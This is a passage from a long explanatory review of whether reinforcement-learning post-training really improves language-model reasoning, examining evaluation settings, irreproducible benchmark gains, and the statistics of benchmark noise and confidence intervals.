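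Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and it beat its starting model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect a broader improvement when there is one. The researchers credit the model's new reasoning patterns to DeepSeek-R1, the stronger teacher.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity, but they tested only up to 10 attempts, when the trained model in the two-question example above is still ahead. DeepScaleR, one of three models they tested that were trained with reinforcement learning, lost much of its lead as attempts increased. It beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt and by 0.2 with ten. On AIME 2025, its lead shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2. A fourth model, trained to imitate worked solutions, increased its lead on AIME 2024 from 5.7 points to 13.5.

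Longer training may do more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that early gains came mostly from formatting. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting doesn't explain that rise, but the model may have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The researchers also checked 29 school arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was counted as solving only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt.

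Some results do suggest that training can add ability the starting model lacked. The puzzle-trained model of Maniparambil and colleagues solved more olympiad problems in 32 attempts than its starting model did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend what a model is able to solve. The order of problems might matter because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its answers fail, and practice on easier problems could help it reach a first correct answer.

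### Matching the gain without training

If the starting model already has the ability, a better way of drawing answers from it should bring that ability out. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this by favouring whole answers that the model is likely to produce. The method aims to draw each answer in proportion to its probability raised to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but it doesn't account for how likely the rest of the answer will be.

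Computing this exactly would mean considering every possible answer. Karan and Du instead rewrite parts of an answer repeatedly and tend to keep the versions that the model finds more likely. They report single-answer results about as good as those of a model trained with GRPO, and sometimes better. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the result with a faster method. It also found a smaller benefit for a model already trained with GRPO, as one would expect if the two methods have partly the same effect.

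Later work has weakened the claim. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that these samplers don't reach their intended distribution with realistic compute. A simple procedure that keeps the most likely partial answers produced most of the same gains. Training a model to match the distribution more closely gave inconsistent gains that depended on the model and task. These results undermine the theory behind the method more than the idea that likely answers tend to be better.

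In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that sampling falls well short of training on harder problems. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 84.4%. Power sampling from the starting model reached 73.5%, an improvement less than a fifth as large. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, and more of its answers got stuck in repetition or ended without a result.

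They then combined the two models. The starting model wrote most of each answer, and the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Method | Score on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% |
| Starting model, beginning with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Starting model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

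One word with no mathematics in it recovered 35% of the training gain, and that part is clearly elicitation. The rest is harder to classify. The starting model can evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but the remaining 4% of an average answer is still about 250 tokens, and training may have taught the model to choose those well. When Zhang and colleagues used the starting model's own first choice at the same kinds of position, the score was only 14.7%, so making the model more decisive was not enough.

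### What would show a new skill

A more reliable model helps users who ask a question once, because they care about pass@1 and can't benefit from one correct answer among 256 unless they can recognize it. For a programmer with a good set of tests, the starting model's wider coverage could be more useful. But neither result shows that the model has gained a general skill, and a paper that reports only a higher pass@1 doesn't settle whether it has.

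A higher pass@k doesn't prove that training added new ability. In Talwar and colleagues' experiment, pass@k rose after modest training towards answers the model was already likely to give, although the training contained no information about which answers were correct. The training may only have made garbled answers rarer.

There is also no sharp boundary between better reliability and new ability. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. In one sense the model could already solve the problem before training, but for practical purposes the ability is new.

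A convincing test would therefore have to show a large improvement that simpler methods can't reproduce. Researchers could train a model on puzzles and test it on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess. For comparison, they would give the starting model the best available prompt and about 1,000 attempts at each problem, and train a copy on the same puzzles with random rewards. If the properly trained model regularly solved problems that neither of the others could, and did so again on fresh samples, that would be strong evidence of a new skill that transfers. If the better prompt or the random rewards produced most of the same improvement, elicitation would be the better explanation. The olympiad problems that only Maniparambil and colleagues' puzzle-trained model solved would be a good place to start.

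## The case that many gains come from how the models were tested

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it can come from the test as well as from the training. If the test conditions suited the trained model but not the starting model, the trained model could score higher without having learned anything. A team can cause this without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by copying the starting model's score from an earlier paper that used a different prompt, or by testing both models with a prompt used only in the post-training.

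Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much individual test settings can change a score. They varied one setting at a time, using up to nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| What they changed | Largest effect on a score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster (five compared) | 8 points |
| Evaluation program (two compared) | 4.5 points |

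These are the largest effects they found, not typical ones. Chance also accounts for part of them, since even an average of ten runs on AIME's 30 questions varies by a point or two. But many disputed out-of-domain gains are only 2 to 5 points, so a much smaller mismatch could produce a gain of that size.

### Temperature and top-p

Top-p, like temperature, controls how random a model's answers are. At a top-p of 0.9, the model chooses only among its most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to cover 90% of the probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it ignores the last one.

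RLVR tends to concentrate a model's probability on the answers that were already most likely, and lowering the temperature does something similar. Testers who run models at temperature 1 could therefore attribute to training an improvement they could have got by lowering the temperature.

Among the nine models, higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Higher top-p values also tended to improve accuracy, without the extra variation. All nine had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, directly or through their starting model, so a model that has only been pre-trained might behave differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p separately for each model.

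### Token limits

Testers also cap the number of tokens a model may write. If the model reaches the cap before giving its final answer, the marking program usually counts the answer as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed published scores and found caps from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When they lowered the cap for three models, scores fell. A model that has learned to write shorter answers can therefore gain on a test with a low cap without solving anything new.

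In an extreme example from November 2026, researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of the parameters of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model. Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, which Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reported as a roughly sixfold increase. The before-and-after comparison works the same way as it does for ordinary training, although here the parameters were edited directly.

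According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model repeated itself until it hit the 32,768-token cap on 93% of the problems. The MIT researchers tested it in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Alibaba warns that this model is prone to loops in that mode and leaves the mode off by default. With thinking off, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% in an independent test, depending on how the tester counted answers. The MIT researchers wrote that fixing the loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out.

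Ordinary narrow training can fix the same fault. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned a small fraction of a model's parameters on its own correct answers to MATH training problems. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, 2 to 9 minutes of training raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, and 50 examples were enough. Before training, the model had finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 problems, so the higher score does not show a remarkable improvement in mathematics.

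Which repair looks better also depends on the token cap. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's version scored 39.5% and GPT-6 Astra's edit scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's edit was ahead, with 52.1% to about 45.7% for Syed's version.

### Prompts and answer extraction

Instruction-tuned models are trained to use a chat template, which has markers that separate the user's question from the model's reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with the template and a mathematics instruction, with the template alone, and with only the question. Instruction-tuned models did best with the template and instruction, and worse with no template. But models fresh from pre-training, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better with only the question. Testing a starting model and its post-trained version with the same template can therefore put the starting model at a disadvantage.

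Starting models sometimes fail a question by giving no answer. *SAT-RL*'s starting model, which scored 14.1% on yes-or-no questions, was an obvious case. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines this problem on harder mathematics, using a starting model from the Qwen2.5-Math family and 395 problems that it rarely solved. On 146 of them, more than a quarter of its attempts contained no final boxed answer. Problems with more missing answers also tended to show larger gains after reinforcement learning, but the correlation was only 0.26, so missing answers leave most of the differences in gain between problems unexplained.

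Models can also leave questions unanswered because they decline to guess. In a test of factual questions by Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 1,136 questions, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning left 103 unanswered. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was right 12.5% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model 10.0%. The reinforcement-learning model could still get a higher total score, because some of its extra guesses would be right. A version fine-tuned on written reasoning left 102 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of training with this effect.

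### Software, hardware and rounding

Evaluation programs differ in their prompts, in how they run the model and in how they find its answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two such programs on AIME 2024, keeping the model, hardware and sampling settings the same. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. They ran the 30 questions three times, so S1.1-7B's scores differ by only 4 correct answers out of 90, which could easily be chance.

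Running the same mathematics test, AIME, on a different computer cluster changed one 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by up to 8 points and a 7-billion-parameter model's by up to 6. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of hardware sensitivity to rounding.

Many testers run models in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore rounds to 1, and adding another 0.003 still rounds to 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 rounds to 1.008. The order of addition can depend on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many questions they handle at once.

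These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the model generates a different word, the rest of its reasoning can change too.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. They used temperature 0, which should in principle give the same answer every time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score was 9.15 points. On a 30-question test, a standard deviation that large means the highest and lowest of the 12 scores were at least six questions apart. The variation disappeared in a 32-bit format. In BF16, the standard deviation was much smaller on MATH-500, at 1.04 points, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME, at 1.71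 points.

There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour the trained model, so over many runs it should add noise rather than a consistent advantage. A single run at temperature 0 is riskier. A tester who repeats it on the same machine may get the same score each time and mistake it for an exact measurement, even though different hardware could have given a very different score.

### Published scores that fell when others repeated the test

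If a score can't be reproduced, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises first checking the sample size, sampling settings and answer extractor. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran many published models with the same software, tuning the settings for each model and running each AIME exam ten times. Tu and colleagues ran a similar test with 32 answers per question. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for four models that other teams trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning.

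| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |

The starting model scored 28.7% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Open-RS3's published score is 18.0 points higher than that, but its rerun score is only 1.0 point higher. For DeepScaleR, the gain falls from 14.4 points to 8.3. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only model trained from this starting point with robust, significant improvements across their tests. The two sets of reruns roughly agree, which makes it more likely that the published scores were too high.

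Other gains held up in the same reruns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and Oat-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4%. Open Reasoner Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9%. Differences of 15 to 19 points on 500 questions are too large to explain by ordinary variation in settings. But the starting models had little or no post-training, so part of the gain could still come from drawing out abilities they already had. The training and the tests were also both in mathematics.

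Published scores can also be too low. Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores from seven trained models with their own results. Eight of the published scores were higher and six were lower. On AIME 2024, six of seven published scores were too high, by up to 15.8 points. On AMC'23, both published scores they checked were too low, by 4.6 and 6.4 points. The comparison shows that published scores are unreliable, but it doesn't include the starting models, so it can't show how much the gains shrink.

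### Starting models that scored too low

A gain also looks too large if the starting score is too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models with Alibaba's official figures or those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting scores were well below those figures, and in several cases the trained model's score was also below them. The three researchers suspect that the causes were unsuitable prompts, sampling temperatures and token limits, as well as answer extractors that missed correct answers.

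One of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, the paper by Shao and colleagues on random and wrong rewards. It reports a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Prabhu co-wrote both the audit and the Hochlehnert paper, so they aren't independent, but the papers on two other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6%. Shao and colleagues also got 64.4% when they made the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python.

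Measured from a starting score of 64.3%, the gain from rewarding correct answers would be 14.2 points instead of 29.1, and the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 instead of 21.4. Rewarding any boxed answer would lower the score by about a point.

That calculation assumes that the better test setup would help only the starting model. It might help the trained models just as much, in which case every score would rise by about 15 points and the gains would stay the same. The only way to find out is to run both models through the same setup. Chandak and colleagues couldn't do that because, as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. The gain from correct rewards would be 14 points if the better setup didn't help the trained model at all, 29 points if it helped both models equally, and somewhere in between if it helped the trained model less than the starting model.

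Their audit is therefore good evidence that these papers don't establish the size of their gains, but it can't show that the gains are absent. Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that a gain doesn't show that training improved reasoning if a better prompt or a different temperature can produce the same gain.

### Unequal numbers of answers

Tu and colleagues also object to comparisons in which the trained model gets more attempts than the starting model. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. Comparing the trained model's pass@5 with the starting model's pass@1 would therefore show a gain of 47 points even if the models were identical. Papers sometimes use "accuracy" for pass@1, for pass@k or for a majority vote over many answers, so readers can miss the mismatch.

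One remedy is to give both models the same number of attempts and plot their accuracy as that number rises. The plot would show whether the trained model leads at every number of attempts or only at some.

Two models that give the same number of answers may still use different amounts of computation. If training makes a model's answers three times as long, each attempt uses about three times as many tokens, so a fair comparison of computation would allow the starting model three attempts, provided it had some way to choose among them. Unequal computation can also favour the starting model. *Reasoning with Sampling* matched GRPO's results without training, but its method used extra computation for every answer.

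### The same settings or the best settings for each model

Testers can justify either giving the original and trained models identical settings or putting equal effort into finding the best settings for each. Both methods lead to the same conclusion when the trained model is better at every reasonable setting, but they can lead to different conclusions when training changes which settings work best.

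The edited Qwen3.5-0.8B shows how large the disagreement can be. Novaknown reports the MATH-500 scores from an independent replication by Jonathan Coletti:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The edit raised the score by 42.8 points with thinking on for both models, lowered it by 2.2 with thinking off for both, and raised it by 4.4 with each model in its better mode. All three comparisons are fair in some sense, but they measure different things. The first shows that the edit repaired thinking mode, and the last shows how much it raised the best score a user could get.

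Comparing each model at its own best settings is usually the better test of a claim about general capability, because it removes gains that anyone could get by changing a prompt or a temperature. Identical settings are more useful to someone who has to run both models in a fixed system, or who wants to know how training changed behaviour under one set of conditions. But identical settings can favour the trained model, because the researchers who trained it usually choose them and may well choose the prompt they used in training.

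The test setup also affects the scores of the strongest commercial models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the benchmark's organizers, ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

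The version before GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. So the newer version gained 7.6 points with the standard setup and 0.1 with the adapted one, where there was almost no room to improve. Someone who compared the old model's standard score with the new model's adapted score would see a gain of 37 points, nearly all of it due to the setup.

Tuning the settings for each model also introduces bias, because the best of several scores is partly luck. Suppose a model's AIME score doesn't depend on temperature but varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. A tester who tries 11 temperatures once each and keeps the highest score will overstate the model's ability by about 8 points on average. If the tester does this only for the trained model, those 8 points will look like a gain from training. Testers can avoid this by choosing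 the settings on a separate set of questions and trying the same number of settings for both models.

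## Is the gain larger than chance?

Even under well-matched settings, a test score depends partly on luck. A model that gets 9 of AIME's 30 questions right today might get 11 tomorrow, and might have got 7 on a different year's exam. A gain is worth explaining only if it is larger than such differences. The calculations in this section treat both models as fixed, so they leave out the variation that repeating the training would add.

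### Noise from answers and noise from questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation in a benchmark score. Prediction noise arises because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the benchmark holds only some of the questions it could have held. A claim about general capability extends to questions outside the benchmark, so data noise matters when judging it. Someone who cares only about one fixed list of questions can ignore data noise.

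By the law of total variance, the variances from the two sources add up to the total. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, the model's chance of solving question i is p_i, and its average chance is p. Then:

p(1 − p) = mean of (p_i − p)² + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term on the right is the data variance, which is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. The second is the prediction variance, which is large when the model often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

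For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average is 50%, the total variance is 0.25, the data variance is 0.16 and the prediction variance is 0.09. To find the noise in a 30-question score, we divide each variance by 30 and take the square root. That gives 7.3 points of data noise and 5.5 points of prediction noise, or 9.1 points together. (The squares add up, not the numbers themselves.)

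Using ten answers per question cuts prediction noise from 5.5 points to 1.7, but total noise only falls from 9.1 to 7.5. Repeated runs would give nearly the same score, but a different set of 30 questions could easily move it by 7 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that it can turn noise from sampling answers into noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance due to the choice of questions.

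### Three standard errors

The standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the tester could repeat the test with new questions and new answers. Miller's basic formula is:

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

The standard error of a model's average score is √(Var(s)/n), where s is the score on each question, averaged over its answers if there are several, and n is the number of questions. The variance measures how much the question scores differ, and it is divided by n because an average over more questions varies less. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction answered correctly. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average score to 1.96 above it. If the method works properly, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the model's true average.

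For two models tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both models answered the same questions, testers can do better with a paired comparison. They subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and use the variance of those differences, d:

paired SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Subtracting removes the difficulty that both models share. If the trained model scored exactly 5 points higher than the starting model on every question, the differences wouldn't vary and the paired standard error would be zero. The more closely the two models' scores rise and fall together across questions, the more pairing helps. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needed more than twice as many questions as a paired one (the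 median ratio was 2.15).

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

The sum covers every pair of different questions from the same cluster, counted in both orders, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to do well on both questions or badly on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For a paired comparison, testers use the same formula with the difference between the models' scores on each question.

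The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Clusters also matter for puzzle benchmarks in which one program generates many similar items. Fifty items from one generator are good evidence about that puzzle but much weaker evidence about puzzles in general. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) therefore compares methods task by task across 40 tasks. Averaging over the tasks first and then comparing random seeds would hide the differences between tasks and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

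### How large the noise usually is

Wang measured these kinds of noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models. The table shows the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least that much only 5% of the time.

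| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing the two models' results on each question removes the variation from question difficulty that they share, and averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise. Using both helps much more than using one, because each leaves most of the other source of variation in place. A 5-point gain on HumanEval could be clear evidence of improvement or no evidence, depending on how the researchers tested the models and analysed the results.

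Wang also found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. Models with similar overall scores tend to do poorly on the same questions, so pairing cancels much of the data noise, but it can't cancel the randomness in each model's answers. On MATH-500, the paired data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. In one comparison of two training methods that started from the same model, it was about a sixth as large as the prediction noise. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints in that comparison raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

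Papers rarely publish question-level results, so readers often can't calculate a paired standard error. Wang gives a rule of thumb for a published difference based on one answer per question:

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p) / N)

This is the same as the standard error of a single model's score. An unpaired comparison would have twice that variance, and pairing typically removes about half of it, which fits Kotawala's median. The rule gives these rough thresholds:

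| Test | Questions | Assumed score | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 30% | 8.4 points | 16 points |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 70% | 7.2 points | 14 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 85% | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |

Lambert and colleagues reported a gain of 3.3 points on GSM8K. By this rule, that is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same gain on AIME, with one answer per question, would be less than half a standard error.

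The rule underestimates the error on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because pairing helps less there. When researchers average many answers per question, the rule overestimates the error, but we can't use it to work out by how much.

### DeepScaleR and Open-RS3

The reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues show how to do the calculation without question-level data. DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 share a starting model. Over ten runs of AIME 2024, that model averaged 28.7 ± 4.8, DeepScaleR averaged 37.0 ± 6.6 and Open-RS3 averaged 29.7 ± 4.6. The number after ± is the standard deviation of the ten scores, which measures how far one run typically is from the average.

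The standard error of a ten-run average is the standard deviation of single runs divided by √10. That is 6.6/√10, or 2.1 points, for DeepScaleR and 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points, for the starting model. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2.1² + 1.5²), or about 2.6 points. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is 3.2 times that standard error, so prediction noise is very unlikely to explain it.

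Open-RS3's gain is 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 2.1. Two identical models would differ by at least 1.0 point in more than half of such comparisons, so the result gives no reason to think that Open-RS3 is better than its starting model on this test. It doesn't prove that the training achieved nothing either, because the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points.

With one run of each model instead of ten, the standard error for DeepScaleR's gain would have been 8.2 points, about as large as the gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They report standard deviations between runs of 5 to 15 points across their models and tests. The 15-point figure is probably the difference between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of scores on 30 independently answered questions can't exceed 9.1 points.

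More runs reduce this noise about as fast as the formula predicts. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question on AIME 2024 and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds. The standard deviation between the repeats was 0.7 to 1.2 points.

However, neither of the standard errors for DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 covers data noise. All ten runs used the same 30 questions, so they can't show how much the gain would change on 30 others. DeepScaleR's gain is equivalent to about two and a half questions, and there are very different ways to get there:

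- If the model's chance of success rose by 8.3 points on every question, a different exam of similar difficulty would probably show the same gain.
- If its chance rose by 83 points on three questions and stayed the same on the other 27, data noise alone would add a standard error of about 4.5 points. An exam without questions like those three would show no gain.

Question-level results would distinguish these cases. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* collected such results for several models trained from this starting model, including DeepScaleR and Open-RS3, with 64 answers per problem. On 156 problems that the starting model rarely solved, prediction noise accounted for only 5% of the variance in gains between problems. Nearly all the rest arose because the training helped much more on some problems than on others. If we scale the prediction noise up to a single answer per problem, it would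 be roughly twice the data noise.

If we apply that ratio to AIME 2024, data noise is roughly half of 8.2 points, or 4.1 points. Combining this with the 2.6 points of prediction noise left after ten runs gives a total standard error of 4.8 points. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain is only 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The ratio comes from hard problems and may not fit AIME exactly, but the estimate shows that a gain can be clearly larger than prediction noise and still depend on which questions were in the exam.

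Testing on a second exam helps more than running the first one again. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR scored 30.3% and the starting model 22.3%, a gain of 8.0 points. With the same assumption about data noise, the average gain across both exams' 60 questions is about 2.4 standard errors. But in the paper's separate comparison of repeated attempts, the single-attempt gain on AIME 2025 was only 4.4 points, which would lower the average gain to about two standard errors. So DeepScaleR probably improved at AIME problems, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

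### Misread error bars

Papers use the ± sign for several different quantities. For DeepScaleR's AIME 2024 score, the standard deviation of a single run is 6.6 points, the standard error of the average is 2.1 and the 95% interval is about ±4.1, counting prediction noise only. A reader who takes 37.0 ± 6.6 as a confidence interval would think the average was less precise than it is, at least for the 30 questions on that test. Printing ±2.1 instead of ±6.6 would also make the same result look about three times as steady. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by stating that its ± values are standard deviations across random seeds, not standard errors.

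Another common mistake is to check whether two models' intervals overlap, because a difference can be significant even when they do. If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart. An unpaired test requires a difference of only 2.8, and a paired test typically requires about 2. The ranges that Hochlehnert and colleagues report for DeepScaleR (30.4% to 43.6%) and its starting model (23.9% to 33.5%) overlap too, although prediction noise is very unlikely to explain the gap. The right approach is to calculate one interval for the difference and see whether it includes zero.

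A more serious mistake is to count repeated answers as new questions. In the earlier example, the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. If it answers each of 30 questions ten times, treating all 300 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points, but the correct figure is 7.5 points.

Researchers can avoid this by averaging the answers to each question first, or by keeping them together in a bootstrap. In a bootstrap, a program draws questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until it has a new test of the same size. It calculates the gain on the new test, repeats the whole process thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains. *GlyphBench* (2026), which trains a model on its own set of games, uses this method and keeps each problem's four answers together. On AIME 2026,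 the model scored 85% both before and after training, and the interval for the change was −5.8 to +5.8 points. This result is consistent with a moderate gain or loss.

The same method works for more complicated quantities. In Zhang and colleagues' token-borrowing experiment, the borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the training gain on AIME, with a bootstrap interval of 77% to 109%. Their conclusion that most of the gain comes from a small share of tokens holds throughout that range.

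### Intervals on very small tests

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows that curve, but 30 questions may be too few for the approximation to work well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests. Ordinary bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

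The failures are easiest to see near 0 and 100%. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this when they applied the formula to published results on the 15 questions of the second AIME 2025 paper. They recommend the Wilson interval for a single model that answers each question once. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

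(p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √(4np(1 − p) + z²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The added terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and stop it from shrinking to nothing.

| Correct answers out of 30 | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% |
| 28 | 84% to 102% | 79% to 98% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

The Wilson formula doesn't apply to a difference between two models. For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods gave intervals with the right coverage. These methods start from a broad assumption about how good the models might be and update it with the test results. This suggests that the AIME intervals in *GlyphBench* are somewhat too narrow, even though they account for repeated answers correctly.

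To get a yes-or-no verdict, researchers can use an exact test instead. If each model answers each question once, the test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that got such a question right, so the calculation is the same as for coin tosses. Suppose there are five such questions and the trained model gets all of them right, a gain of 17 points on AIME. A split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. With six out of six, the probability would be 3.1%.

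When each model answers every question several times, a related test repeatedly swaps the two models' average scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. *KACE* (2026) used this test on 30 AIME 2025 questions. Its method scored higher than every alternative it was compared with, but the paper claims only this ordering, not statistical significance.

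However, a better method of calculation can't make up for too few questions. Miller estimates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, assuming the two models have moderately similar strengths and there is no prediction noise. In another of his examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. A model and its trained version are often more alike than the models he assumes, so a smaller test may be enough. Still, finding no significant change on AIME is usually weak evidence that nothing changed.

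### Testing on many benchmarks

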